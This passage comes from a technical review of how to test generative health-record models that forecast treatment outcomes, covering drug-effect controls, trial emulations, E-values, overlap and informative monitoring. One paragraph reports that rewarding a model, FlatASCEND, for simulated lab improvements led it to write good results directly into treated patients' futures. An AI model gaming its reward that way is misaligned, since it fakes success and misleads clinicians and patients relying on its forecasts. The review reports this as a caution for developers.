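| Propofol, at start of ventilation | Low blood pressure within 2 hours | Up | +2.2 |
| Dexamethasone, in ventilated COVID-19 patients | Glucose above 180 mg/dL within 24 hours | Up | +10.9 |
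| Insulin, at high potassium | Next potassium below 5.5 mmol/L within 4 hours | Up | +1.8 |
| Potassium chloride, at high potassium | Next potassium below 5.5 mmol/L within 4 hours | Down | +1.3 |
| Norepinephrine (a vasopressor), at low blood pressure | Next blood pressure back above the limit within 1 hour | Up | −1.4 |

The forecasts passed the test for all four side effects. Two of the effects were specific to the drug. The other drugs tested at high potassium raised the risk of low glucose by at most 0.6 points, and dexmedetomidine slowed the heart about twice as much as the other sedatives. Propofol's effect on blood pressure was less informative because the other two sedatives lowered it just as much. Pantoprazole changed almost nothing. Three of its effects were statistically distinguishable from zero, but none exceeded 0.6 points.

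The opposite treatment did not worsen the forecast in any of the four situations where the researchers tried one. Potassium chloride, which raises potassium, improved the potassium forecast nearly as much as insulin, which lowers it. When oxygen was low, turning the ventilator's oxygen down improved the forecast about as much as turning it up. When glucose was low, insulin, which lowers it further, helped about as much as sugar. The forecast effect of norepinephrine also had the wrong sign, as expected from the vasopressor example.

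Lyu and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the potassium result. Blood cells can burst in the sample tube and leak potassium, giving a falsely high reading. A doctor who recognises this may still order potassium chloride, and the next reading is lower. The order is therefore a sign that the high reading was false, which is not otherwise recorded.

The potassium figures come from the second of two planned outcomes. On the primary outcome, a potassium below 6.0 within two hours, the effects were smaller, at +1.1 points for insulin and +0.7 for potassium chloride, and the confidence interval for potassium chloride included zero. Potassium chloride should have lowered the probability of this outcome, but it still did not.

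Part of the glucose result may have come from how often the simulated hospital measured glucose. The analysis counted only simulated futures with a measurement within the hour, and adding sugar to the record raised the share of futures that had one from 35% to 48%. Measurement frequency cannot explain the oxygen result, since about 98% of futures in every arm included a measurement.

The most likely cause of these errors is that the records omit some of what doctors knew. The transformer is probably not the cause, because a standard tree-based model that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the same situations made larger errors. In that model, norepinephrine appeared to lower the chance of recovery by 14.7 points, and insulin appeared to keep potassium high. Inverse probability weighting did no better.

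### Two trial emulations

Lyu and colleagues also imitated two randomised trials, using patients who met approximately the same entry criteria. In ROSE, early use of a muscle-relaxing drug did not change mortality in patients with severe lung injury. TWICE's prediction was consistent with this, with a change of +1.3 points (confidence interval −2.6 to +5.1). In RECOVERY, dexamethasone reduced deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients (rate ratio 0.64), but TWICE predicted little or no benefit (risk ratio 0.95, 0.88 to 1.04).

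The agreement with ROSE is weak evidence. No drug in either emulation, including pantoprazole, changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 points, so TWICE's predictions would probably have matched any trial that found no effect. The emulations were also small, with 36 and 32 patients, and they counted deaths in hospital rather than deaths within the trials' fixed follow-up periods.

The ROSE result also depended on the maximum number of tokens allowed for each simulated future. To save computing time, researchers stop a simulation at this limit and exclude it if the patient's outcome is still unknown. A low limit can exaggerate mortality because futures that end in early death are more likely to finish before the cutoff. The muscle relaxant appeared to raise mortality by 14.3 percentage points with a limit of 4,096 tokens and by 8.2 points with 8,192. The excess disappeared only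 at the highest limit, 32,768, which the researchers had chosen in advance for their main result.

### How many did FlatASCEND get right?

In May 2026, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath ran a similar test in *FlatASCEND* on a smaller model trained on hospital records. For most comparisons, they took 500 patients, cut each record just before the first dose of a drug, and simulated futures with the drug and with a comparator. The table gives changes in laboratory values in fifths of the usual range of results, so +1 would move a patient up to the next fifth.

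| Drug and outcome | Simulated change | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, clotting time (INR) | +0.052 | Correct |
| Steroid, glucose | +0.119 | Correct |
| Furosemide against spironolactone, potassium | −0.061 | Correct |
| Diuretic, potassium | −0.040 | Correct |
| Vasopressor, deaths | +6.9 points | Correct as a "treatment-context" association |
| Statin in sepsis, deaths | −0.4 points | Correct as a "treatment-context" association |
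| Insulin, glucose | +0.104 | Wrong |
| Steroid in sepsis, deaths | +1.4 points | Wrong |
| Anticoagulants as a group, clotting time | −0.011 | Wrong |
| Statin, glucose (no effect expected) | +0.012 | Wrong |

Sainsbury and colleagues count four correct drug effects, two correct treatment-context associations and four errors. Lyu and colleagues summarise the same results as six of ten in the expected direction, with a failed null control.

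For someone choosing a treatment, a count of six is too generous. Sainsbury and colleagues accept the simulated rise in deaths after a vasopressor because it matches the records, in which sicker patients receive the drug. They count the simulated rise in glucose after insulin as an error, although it happens for the same reason, since doctors prescribe insulin to people whose glucose is high. Both results are wrong as estimates of what the drug does. The fairest count is four, or five if the tiny change with statins counts as agreement with a trial that found no benefit.

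The successes fit the pattern in TWICE. Raised glucose is a side effect of steroids, and potassium loss is usually a side effect of diuretics. Warfarin is meant to lengthen clotting time, but doctors prescribe it because a patient is at risk of clots, so the order is probably only weakly related to how clotting time was already changing.

Sainsbury and colleagues also shuffled the events in each patient's record before simulating. This roughly halved the effects of steroids on glucose and diuretics on potassium, but left the false effect of insulin about the same size. The insulin error therefore seems to come from a general association between the drug and high glucose, which hardly depends on the patient's history.

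Realistic simulated records are also weak evidence that a model's what-if forecasts are accurate. On several measures of how closely simulated records resembled real ones, FlatASCEND did no better than a model that generated each event using only the one before it.

### HealthFormer and 41 trial results

In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts from their model, HealthFormer, with the results of many more trials. They trained it on detailed measurements of blood, sleep, diet and body composition from a research cohort of more than 15,000 people. For each published result, they created artificial patients resembling the trial's participants, added the treatment to these patients' records, and simulated the change in a measurement such as cholesterol.

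HealthFormer predicted the right direction of effect in all 41 comparisons, and the predicted size fell within the published 95% confidence interval in 30. Some of the largest errors were for strong drugs. HealthFormer predicted that rosuvastatin would lower LDL cholesterol by 24.7%, compared with 46% in the trial, and that high-dose semaglutide would reduce weight by 8.3%, compared with 14.9%. Lutsker and colleagues attribute these underestimates mainly to the training cohort, in which few people had such large changes. HealthFormer also overestimated some effects on blood pressure, predicting a 10.1% fall with ramipril (2.4% in the trial) and a 9.8% fall with empagliflozin (3.1%).

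The perfect score on direction is weaker evidence than it seems. The treatments compared all improve the measurement, so a model that forecast some improvement after any treatment would also have scored 41 out of 41. The results are changes from baseline, and people who start a study with high blood pressure or cholesterol often improve somewhat without treatment. The comparison did not include inert treatments or ones that worsen the measurement, which would have tested whether the model forecasts improvement regardless of treatment.

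The count of 30 also depends on how precise each trial was. A prediction of 15.0% for losartan counted as a miss against a published value of 17.4% because that trial's interval was narrow. The same prediction for losartan with empagliflozin was further from the published value of 10.8%, but it counted as a success because the interval reached 15.1%.

Lutsker and colleagues do not present HealthFormer as a causal model. They tested it on 200 participants in a nutrition trial, where predicted and actual six-month changes in diastolic blood pressure correlated at 0.78. The predictions were for the diets participants actually followed, and the model's inputs included their glucose readings, meals and some clinic measurements from those six months.

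### Hiding the name of the treatment

A model may predict a trial's result well without knowing anything about the drug, because the disease, the outcome and the type of comparator already reveal a lot. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measures how much the drug itself contributes. The benchmark contains 9,996 differences between treatment and comparison groups, from 7,207 registered trials. Each simulator makes predictions with full information and again with everything that identifies the treatment removed. Its "interventional skill" is

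1 − (mean squared error with the treatment shown ÷ mean squared error with the treatment hidden).

An interventional skill of zero means that knowing the treatment did not help. Koyun tested a conventional machine-learning model trained on earlier trials in the registry. Its interventional skill was −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05), so it did better without knowing the treatment. It still removed 21% of the error of a trivial baseline, which could be mistaken for an ability to predict treatment effects.

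A large language model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) when given the trial protocols. In a version of the test that also included group descriptions from the posted results, swapping the two groups reversed the sign of 86% of its predictions, and naming an unrelated drug made the predictions worse than naming no drug. This suggests that the model used the drug's identity. Its training data may have included some of the results. Koyun could not rule this out because no suitable trials finished after the training data ended.

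The score probably understates how much a simulator has learned about treatments, because the remaining text still contains clues about the hidden drug. From that text alone, a smaller language model could guess the drug's class 45% of the time, against 2% by chance.

These simulators predict results for groups in a trial, so the scores do not apply to TWICE or HealthFormer. A developer could adapt the idea by training a second copy of a record model with every drug name replaced by "drug ordered". Both copies would need to be scored against randomised results, because in ordinary records a drug's name can improve forecasts just by revealing the diagnosis.

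### Running these controls on a new model

A developer should first write down the decision the model is meant to inform, the outcomes, the expected direction of each effect and the result that would count as a failure. Farzi, Kipps and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins*, recommend a verdict of pass, fail or indeterminate. Under their rule, a claim fails if the model fails any mandatory check, however well it does elsewhere. A claim that TWICE can guide the choice of treatment for high potassium would therefore fail, even though its forecasts are accurate and it predicts side effects correctly.

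The developer should test every treatment the model will advise on alongside an opposite treatment in the same clinical situation, because TWICE's results with pantoprazole did not reveal the problem with potassium chloride. The right and opposite treatments should be compared with each other as well as with no treatment. If both lead to similar improvements, this suggests that the model is responding to the fact that a doctor acted.

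A drug chosen as inert must have no effect on the outcome being tested. Statins are a doubtful choice for glucose, for example, because they slightly raise the risk of diabetes. The developer should also decide in advance how large a change would matter, since a wide confidence interval that includes zero is inconclusive. A finding of no effect is weak evidence unless some other treatment does change the same outcome in the simulation.

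The simulations should use patients the model has not seen, insert orders at realistic times, and run long enough for nearly every future to reach an outcome. It also helps to check that the outcome is measured about equally often in each arm. Statistical tests should treat each patient as one observation, however many futures the model generates. When Sainsbury and colleagues pooled 200 futures for each of 200 patients, the effect of warfarin appeared highly significant (p < 0.0001), but a test on the 200 patients found no clear effect (p = 0.72). The main analysis applied the same test to 500 patients and found a clear effect.

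Developers should not train the model to pass these tests. Sainsbury and colleagues tried rewarding an earlier version of FlatASCEND for simulated improvements in laboratory values. The model learned to insert good results directly into treated patients' simulated futures, and all three drug comparisons that had been correct became wrong.

| Control | What a failure suggests | What a pass leaves open |
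|---|---|---|
| Known side effect | The model has not learned this action of the drug | Whether the drug's intended effect is confounded |
| Inert drug | Orders shift the forecast whatever the drug does | Bias in drugs that doctors choose because of the outcome |
| Opposite treatment | An order acts as a sign of the patient's condition | Whether the size of the effect is right |
| Trial that found no effect | The model predicts a benefit or harm that is not there | Whether the model can detect any effect on that outcome |
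| Trial that found an effect | The model misses or misjudges a real effect | Other drugs and other kinds of patients |

A model that passed every control would have the right average responses in the situations tested. Its estimates could still be several times too large or too small, because most of the controls test only the direction of an effect. They could also be wrong for some groups of patients, such as people with failing kidneys, unless the developer repeats the controls within those groups.

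## Checking what the records leave out

TWICE's forecast that potassium chloride would help patients with high potassium probably went wrong because doctors knew something that nobody had written down. Any counterfactual outcome predictor can fail this way, however accurately it predicts recorded outcomes. It can also fail because almost no similar patients received one of the treatments, or because staff took measurements only when they were worried. Developers can check for each of these problems, but no check can prove that a model is free of them.

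### Outcomes the treatment cannot affect

Frailty, family wishes and a clinician's impression that someone looks ill often go unrecorded. Health records also routinely lack social and behavioural information, as *Sequential Deconfounding for Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounders* (2021) points out. Researchers can check for the resulting bias using a negative control outcome, an outcome that the treatment cannot plausibly change. If treated and untreated patients still differ in that outcome after adjustment, the difference must come from bias or chance.

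COVID-19 vaccines should have little effect on deaths from other causes. Yet *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes a cohort of nearly 7 million people in which recipients of mRNA vaccines died from other causes at 0.38 to 0.48 times the comparison group's rate, even after adjustment. Healthier people had evidently been more likely to get vaccinated. A model trained on total mortality would therefore greatly exaggerate the vaccines' benefit, although this does not mean that they failed to prevent COVID-19 deaths.

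Adjusting for more variables may not remove such a difference. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines against severe COVID-19 among patients with cancer* matched vaccinated and unvaccinated patients in Catalonia and still found fewer non-COVID deaths among the vaccinated. Adjusting for earlier flu vaccination and excluding recently hospitalised patients narrowed the gap in hospital admissions but not in deaths. Most of the difference appeared right after vaccination, probably because some of the unvaccinated were already close to death.

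Researchers can also check for bias by looking at a period when the treatment should have little effect. *High-dose influenza vaccination and mortality among predominantly male, white, senior veterans* compared high-dose with standard flu vaccine. After the researchers excluded people with a predicted one-year mortality above 5%, the high-dose vaccine appeared to prevent 2% of deaths from heart and lung disease early in the season and 25% when influenza was widespread. That pattern is encouraging, but the early estimate had a confidence interval from −28% to 32%, so it could not rule out a bias as large as the apparent benefit.

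A useful negative control must share the hidden causes of the outcome of interest. *Emulating the LEADER trial in China* compared liraglutide, a diabetes drug, with another drug class and found no difference in fractures (hazard ratio 1.02) or head injuries (1.00). Frail people fall more often, so these results give some reassurance that frailty did not bias the comparison. They are weaker evidence about smoking, which the study lists as a possible unmeasured confounder, because smoking is more closely linked to heart attacks than to falls. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* also cautions against treating null results on negative controls as proof that no bias remains. If a negative control does show a difference, the result does not identify the cause.

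A developer can apply this to a predictor by training the same model on the negative control outcome and comparing its forecasts under each treatment. The forecasts should be nearly equal, overall and within patient groups. The groups matter because *COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness Against Mortality in the Omicron Period* found that the bias from healthier people getting vaccinated was especially large at older ages. *Assessing healthy vaccinee effect in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies* describes an opposite bias, which arises when people with existing illnesses are more likely to get vaccinated. If one bias dominated among the old and the other among the young, they could cancel out in the overall comparison while the forecasts for both groups were wrong.

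### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how much hidden confounding it would take to change a conclusion. Its most popular summary is the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. If a drug appears to multiply the risk of death by 0.7, the inverse is 1.43 and the E-value is 1.43 + √(1.43 × 0.43), or about 2.2.

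Suppose the hidden confounder is frailty, and doctors tend to withhold the drug from frail patients. To explain away the whole apparent benefit, frailty could be 2.2 times as common among untreated patients as among treated ones and multiply the risk of death by 2.2, over and above everything the model already adjusts for. If one of these links is weaker, the other must be stronger. The most that a confounder can distort a risk ratio is

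B = (a × b) / (a + b − 1),

where a is how many times as common it is in one group as in the other, and b is how many times it multiplies the risk. If frailty were only 1.5 times as common among the untreated, it would have to multiply the risk by 10 to produce the required distortion of 1.43.

These are minimum strengths, because a confounder causes the most distortion only when every untreated patient is frail. If 40% of untreated patients and 18% of treated ones were frail, and frailty multiplied the risk by 2.2, a drug with no effect would appear to have a risk ratio of 0.82, not 0.7.

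Whether an E-value of 2.2 is reassuring depends on the disease. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming the likely hidden confounders and comparing the E-value with the strength of measured ones. It also recommends reporting an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to no effect. If the interval around 0.7 ran from 0.5 to 0.95, that second E-value would be only 1.3. A developer may also care about a threshold other than no effect. If doctors would use the drug only when it cuts risk by at least a tenth, hidden confounding would only have to explain the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, a ratio of 0.9/0.7, and the E-value falls to 1.9.

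When a strategy involves several treatment decisions, a hidden confounder can distort the result at each one. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* extends the E-value to this case by multiplying the distortions from each decision. If T decisions contribute equally, each needs to distort the result only by the T-th root of the risk ratio. For the risk ratio of 0.7, the required strength of confounding falls from 2.2 with one decision to 1.7 at each of two and 1.2 at each of ten. In a published study of insulin resistance and heart disease, the same method lowers the E-value from 2.09 to 1.63 at each of two time points.

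The extension of the E-value to a series of treatment decisions assumes that hidden confounding at different times does not interact. An E-value also does not show the direction of the actual bias. In the illustrative simulation, the true risk ratio was 1.87 and the estimate that left out the hidden confounders was 1.73, so the confounding had made the effect look too small. However, the reported E-value of 1.96 at each of two decisions refers to a confounder that would have made the effect look too large.

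### Ranges for individual predictions

An E-value usually describes an average effect. For an individual prediction, a sensitivity model can replace each predicted risk with a range. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that hidden factors multiply or divide the odds of treatment implied by a patient's recorded history by at most Γ. With Γ = 2, a patient whose history implies a 50% chance of treatment may have had a true chance between 33% and 67%.

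Suppose half the patients with a certain history took a drug. Of those who took it, 20% died, compared with 30% of the rest. To predict the risk if everyone took the drug, we need to know what the untreated half's risk would have been on it. With no hidden confounding, it would also be 20%. With Γ = 2, it could be from 10% to 40%, so the average over both halves could be from 15% to 30%. The same calculation gives a risk of 22.5% to 45% if no one took the drug. These ranges overlap, so we can no longer conclude that the drug helps.

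The developer can try smaller values of Γ to find where the ranges first touch. In this example, they touch at Γ = 1.5, when both include 25%. The recommendation to treat is therefore safe only if hidden factors change the odds of treatment by a factor of less than 1.5.

Nobody can estimate Γ from the data. One rough guide is to drop an important recorded confounder, such as lactate in sepsis, and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If they triple for some patients, a Γ of 1.5 looks too low. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) uses neural networks to calculate bounds under a broad class of sensitivity models that includes this one, but the user still has to choose Γ.

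Ranges widen quickly over several decisions. *When Treatments Spill Over* (2026) applies a similar model to four decisions, where hidden confounding can multiply a patient's weight by anything from Γ⁻⁴ to Γ⁴. Even with Γ = 1.5, the weight can range from about one-fifth to five times its original value.

### Can treatment patterns reveal a hidden confounder?

Some researchers have tried to infer unrecorded confounders from the combinations of treatments patients receive. A patient who looks worse than her chart suggests may receive antibiotics, a blood pressure drug and a ventilator. If these treatments occur together more often than the recorded measurements explain, the pattern might reveal how ill she was. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018), by the statisticians Yixin Wang and David Blei, turned this idea into a method called the deconfounder. It estimates a few hidden variables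 that would make the treatments independent of one another, then adjusts for them as if they were recorded confounders. A confounder that influences only one treatment leaves no such pattern, so the method assumes that all such confounders have been recorded.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) argue in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* that making treatments independent of one another does not remove confounding. One of their examples amounts to four equal groups of patients, who take neither drug, both drugs, only the first or only the second. Those on exactly one drug have a poor prognosis whatever they take, and everyone else has a good one. Taking one drug is independent of taking the other, so the deconfounder detects nothing to adjust for, even though the combination of drugs is completely confounded with prognosis.

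Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, reply that the example violates their assumptions, which they had refined after earlier criticism. One of these is that the treatments together determine the hidden variable exactly. Ogburn and colleagues accept that the refined assumptions are enough to control confounding, but point out that they create a new problem. If the combination of treatments reveals exactly how ill a patient is, then patients at one level of severity never receive the combinations given at another, so the data cannot show how they would fare on those combinations.

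Wang and Blei acknowledge this lack of overlap and make further assumptions to get around it. In *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), Imai and Jiang warn that such restrictions may severely limit where the method applies.

Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, prove that the deconfounder works only if each hidden confounder influences infinitely many treatments, and that an ordinary regression on all the treatments would then also give the right answer in the limit. They repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and found that neither method reliably beat the other. In the original case study, on film actors, both methods estimated that the comic writer Stan Lee's brief cameos increased a film's revenue more than eightfold. Simply adjusting for each film's budget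 gave much more sensible results.

*Time Series Deconfounder* (Bica, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2019) adapted the idea to patient records. At each time step, a recurrent network estimates hidden variables from the patient's history, and a separate model uses them to predict the next outcome. In simulations with three treatments, the predictions were nearly as accurate as those of a model given the true hidden confounder. When the researchers withheld a confounder that affected only one treatment, the predictions were about as poor as those made without any correction.

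They also applied it to 6,256 intensive care patients, where it lowered the error of a weighted recurrent network's blood pressure predictions from 10.3 to between 9.2 and 9.6, depending on the number of hidden variables. This improvement is not evidence that the method removed confounding, because they scored the predictions against outcomes under the treatments patients actually received. A better summary of severity would lower that error even if confounding remained. The estimated variables are calculated from the recorded history, so they add no information for a network that already uses that history well.

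In their 2019 reply to critics, *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.*, Wang and Blei themselves advise against using the deconfounder for treatments that influence one another, such as those in a time series. Intensive care treatments often influence one another. For example, a patient on an invasive ventilator must also receive sedatives.

More recent work has narrowed the claim. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) proves a new result for three or more treatments, but assumes that the hidden confounder takes a limited number of values and that the treatments are otherwise independent. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) concludes that these methods generally lack guarantees without such modelling assumptions. A developer who suspects that frailty is confounding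 a model would do better to collect a frailty score, even if only for a sample of patients, than to infer frailty from prescriptions.

### Treatments that some patients almost never receive

A model can also lack the information it needs even when doctors record everything. Only 1–2% of eligible people have weight-loss surgery each year, according to *A Statistical Framework for Understanding Causal Effects* (Benz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). A large database may still include thousands of these patients, but hardly any who are over 75 or have severe heart disease.

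A developer checks overlap by fitting a model that predicts treatment from the recorded history, then counting how many patients received each treatment at each level of predicted probability. The counts below are invented.

| Estimated chance of receiving the drug | Received it | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 6 | 2,994 |
| 1% to 10% | 125 | 2,375 |
| 10% to 90% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
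| Over 90% | 480 | 20 |

Only six of the 2,611 treated patients are in the top row. For a new patient in that row, a forecast of the drug's effect relies on those six people or on extrapolation from patients unlike her. A forecast without the drug has a similar weakness in the bottom row.

This check depends on the quality of the treatment model. If the model omits kidney function, the check will not reveal that dialysis is automatic above a certain creatinine level. Overlap can also look worse than it is if the model includes variables that affect treatment but not the outcome, such as which doctor was on duty. The developer should therefore repeat the counts within important patient groups, using the variables that doctors consider when choosing a treatment.

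For longer strategies, overlap depends on the chance that a patient will still be following the strategy at the final decision. If patients in one group have a 95% chance of staying on it each hour, 29% will still be following it after 24 hours. In a group with an 80% chance each hour, only 0.5% will. Checking the first hour alone would suggest excellent overlap in both groups.

Poor overlap also widens the bounds on the error from hidden confounding. In the earlier example, half the patients had taken the drug, and the predicted risk with the drug at Γ = 2 ranged from 15% to 30%. If only 2% had taken it, the range would be about 10% to 40%.

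### Trimming, changing the question or declining to predict

When overlap is poor, developers can trim the data by removing patients whose chance of treatment is extreme. In the table above, keeping only those between 10% and 90% would leave 4,000 of the 10,000 patients. Estimates for those 4,000 would be more reliable, but patients like the other 6,000 will still come to the clinic. A developer who trims the training data must also stop the model from making forecasts for such patients.

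Some weighting methods change which patients the estimate describes, but less visibly. *Propensity Score Methods for Confounding Control in Observational Studies of Therapeutics* explains that ordinary inverse probability weighting estimates the average effect across all eligible patients, so every patient must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. Another form of weighting estimates the effect only in people like those who were treated. Overlap weighting concentrates on patients who had a realistic chance of either option. Its averages are stable, but because they describe those patients, they are little help to someone in the top row of the table.

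Restricting eligibility from the start is often better. Benz and colleagues studied adults with a body mass index above 35 and excluded people who had recently been pregnant. They combined 84 monthly cohorts from 2005 to 2011 because each month included few operations. But surgeons' techniques were changing over those seven years, and the average body mass index of surgical patients fell from 47.5 to 43.8, so an effect averaged over the whole period may not apply to a patient deciding today.

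A developer can also replace a strategy that few patients would have followed, such as "ventilate every day for 30 days", with a more realistic one, such as "ventilate for the first three days, then let the doctors decide". The second strategy fixes only three decisions, so the inverse probability weights involve three probabilities instead of 30.

An incremental intervention multiplies everyone's odds of treatment by a chosen number. Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of treatment to 67% and a 1% chance to about 2%. Nobody has to receive a treatment that patients like them never get, so the positivity problem largely disappears. The result describes what would happen if a hospital treated patients somewhat more often. This may help the hospital's managers, but it does not show whether a doctor should treat a particular patient.

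Incremental interventions do not avoid hidden confounding either. In *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects*, Shen, Bacak and Kennedy (2026) show that bounds on incremental effects that allow for hidden confounding can be wider or narrower than those for ordinary treatment comparisons. They report that nobody has yet established practical estimators of the incremental-effect bounds for treatments that change over time. In the sensitivity analysis in *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026), the intervention can no longer mean a shift in doctors' actual habits and has to mean a treatment policy imposed from outside.

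When the decision really is between two treatments and almost no similar patient received one of them, the model should abstain from predicting. Feng and colleagues argue for systems that abstain when the evidence is insufficient. A workable rule might require a minimum number of similar patients who followed each strategy, with the threshold fixed before testing. Developers should report how often the model abstains by age, sex, ethnicity and major illness. If doctors rarely offer a treatment to very old patients, a model that abstains correctly will give those patients less help than others, while one that never abstains will give them predictions based on little evidence.

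### Measurements taken because someone was worried

Statisticians call monitoring "informative" when its timing or frequency is related to the patient's health. A lactate test at three in the morning, for example, suggests that somebody was worried, whatever the result. The usual way to fill the gaps between tests is to carry the last value forward, which makes old and new results look the same. Two patients may both have a recorded lactate of 2.0, one from this morning and the other from three days ago. If doctors are more likely to treat patients they have just tested, comparing treated and untreated patients with a recorded lactate of 2.0 mostly means comparing current values with outdated ones.

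*Evaluating the impact of longitudinal treatment strategies* (Pirondini, Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues, April 2026) measured this bias in 1,000 simulated datasets of 3,000 patients each. It estimated survival after five time steps with weighting, g-computation and targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), a doubly robust method. For each method, the analysis first treated carried-forward values as current. It then added monitoring indicators, which record whether staff took each measurement, as further time-varying confounders.

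| Method | Survival if always ventilated | Survival if never ventilated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 54.2% | 21.3% | 32.9 |
| Weighting, monitoring ignored | 52.3% | 24.6% | 27.7 |
| G-computation, monitoring ignored | 50.5% | 23.4% | 27.1 |
| TMLE, monitoring ignored | 52.2% | 23.7% | 28.5 |
| Weighting with indicators | 54.1% | 21.7% | 32.4 |
| G-computation with indicators | 53.9% | 20.8% | 33.1 |
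| TMLE with indicators | 54.8% | 21.3% | 33.5 |

Analyses that ignored monitoring underestimated the benefit by about a sixth, and including indicators for monitoring corrected nearly all of that error. The bias persisted when Pirondini and colleagues made monitoring random, because treatment still depended on whether a measurement was recent. When they removed that dependence instead, weighting and TMLE were unbiased without the indicators, but g-computation was still biased.

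A developer can check whether having had a test predicts treatment or death after accounting for the test's last recorded value. If it does, the model needs indicators of whether each test was done. Including the time since each test may also help, because a yes-or-no indicator does not capture it.

The correction assumes that a patient's true state influences treatment only through recorded measurements. This is reasonable for the result of a blood test that nobody ordered, but less so for laboured breathing, which a nurse can see without recording it. A blank entry can also mean that someone took a measurement but did not record it. The indicators for whether a measurement was recorded can worsen overlap, because doctors seldom start a major treatment on a day when they measure nothing.

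Pirondini and colleagues then applied the three methods to 827 patients in London intensive care units to compare early with delayed invasive ventilation. The early strategy started ventilation on the first day and continued it for at least three days. The delayed strategy kept patients off the ventilator for three days, then started ventilation by day ten if they were still in intensive care. No randomised trial had compared different starting times. The table gives the estimated risk of death within 30 days, with 95% confidence intervals.

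| Method | Ventilate early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 19.9% (6.9–51.2) | 18.6% (8.3–45.1) |
| G-computation | 17.9% (12.1–25.5) | 13.4% (10.4–17.3) |
| TMLE | 20.8% (18.8–22.8) | 24.3% (20.7–28.0) |

The researchers conclude that timing made little difference. The results could equally be read as inconclusive, since g-computation favours waiting and TMLE favours early ventilation. The two methods' intervals for waiting do not overlap, which suggests that at least one of the models is wrong. Adding monitoring indicators fixed a known fault in the simulation, but in real patients the estimates still changed more with the choice of method than with the choice of treatment.

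### Coarse time steps

The London analysis also had to reduce each day to one row of data. It kept a daily summary of each measurement, such as the lowest or average value, and counted a patient as ventilated if the records showed any invasive ventilation that day. It assumed that the day's measurements came before the day's treatment. But if a patient goes onto a ventilator at nine in the morning and the sedatives lower her blood pressure at noon, the daily record makes the low pressure look like a reason for ventilation when it was a result.

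Shorter steps reduce this error, but they produce many more empty entries and leave far fewer patients who follow any strategy to the end. Hourly steps over 30 days, for example, would mean 720 possible decisions. Analysts can sensibly compromise by using only measurements time-stamped before each treatment decision, then repeating the analysis with shorter and longer steps. If the preferred treatment changes, the data do not support a recommendation at that level of detail. Agreement between the analyses is less informative, because they all lack the same measurements.

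The frequency of monitoring can also change which strategy is best. A rule such as "ventilate when the breathing rate exceeds 30" works differently if nurses check every hour than if they check every 12 hours, because patients checked less often may be much sicker by the time anyone notices. A rule that works in a closely monitored intensive care unit therefore may not work on an ordinary ward.

Unequal monitoring also affects diagnoses and outcomes. People who see doctors more often have more chances to be diagnosed, which can make a treatment that requires regular check-ups seem to cause disease. To detect this, *Retinal Artery Occlusion and Incident Dementia* used three negative control outcomes that are diagnosed in different settings: cataract in eye clinics, a common form of vertigo in neurology, and inguinal hernia in general care. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*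 explains that the unmeasured influences on diagnosis must be the same for the control as for the outcome of interest, so a hernia may be a poor control for a disease that only a specialist can detect.

*The importance of falsification endpoints in observational studies of vaccination* warns that adjusting for recorded illnesses can even add to the bias between social groups when healthier, better-off people are more likely to seek care and receive diagnoses. A poorer patient with untreated diabetes may then have fewer recorded illnesses than a richer patient whose diabetes is under control. A model that treats both records as complete will underestimate the poorer patient's risk, and may wrongly predict that she would benefit little from treatment.

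## Reading results from simulated benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues also tested CAETC on real intensive care patients, but had no counterfactual outcomes to score it against. Researchers therefore rely on simulators, which can rerun the same patient under any treatment plan. Most of the error figures given earlier for neural networks come from two simulators, one for tumours and one for intensive care. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* still used both in October 2026.

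### How the tumour simulator works

The simulator follows the volume of a lung tumour, Y, from day to day. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes*, give the equation, which with slightly different symbols is

Yₜ₊₁ = Yₜ × [1 + ρ log(K / Yₜ) − b Cₜ − (α dₜ + β dₜ²) + εₜ].

The term with ρ is growth, which is proportionally fastest in small tumours and falls to zero as the volume approaches K. Cₜ is the amount of chemotherapy drug in the body, and dₜ is the day's dose of radiotherapy. According to *Beyond Low Error* (Zmysłowski, Turner and Dubrawski, 2026), each round of chemotherapy adds 5 units of drug, half of which disappears every day, while each dose of radiotherapy is 2 units and acts once. The last term, εₜ, is random variation of about 1% of the tumour's volume. Sensitivity to treatment (b, α and β) varies between patients,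 who belong to three types. A network may be given a patient's type but never the sensitivities.

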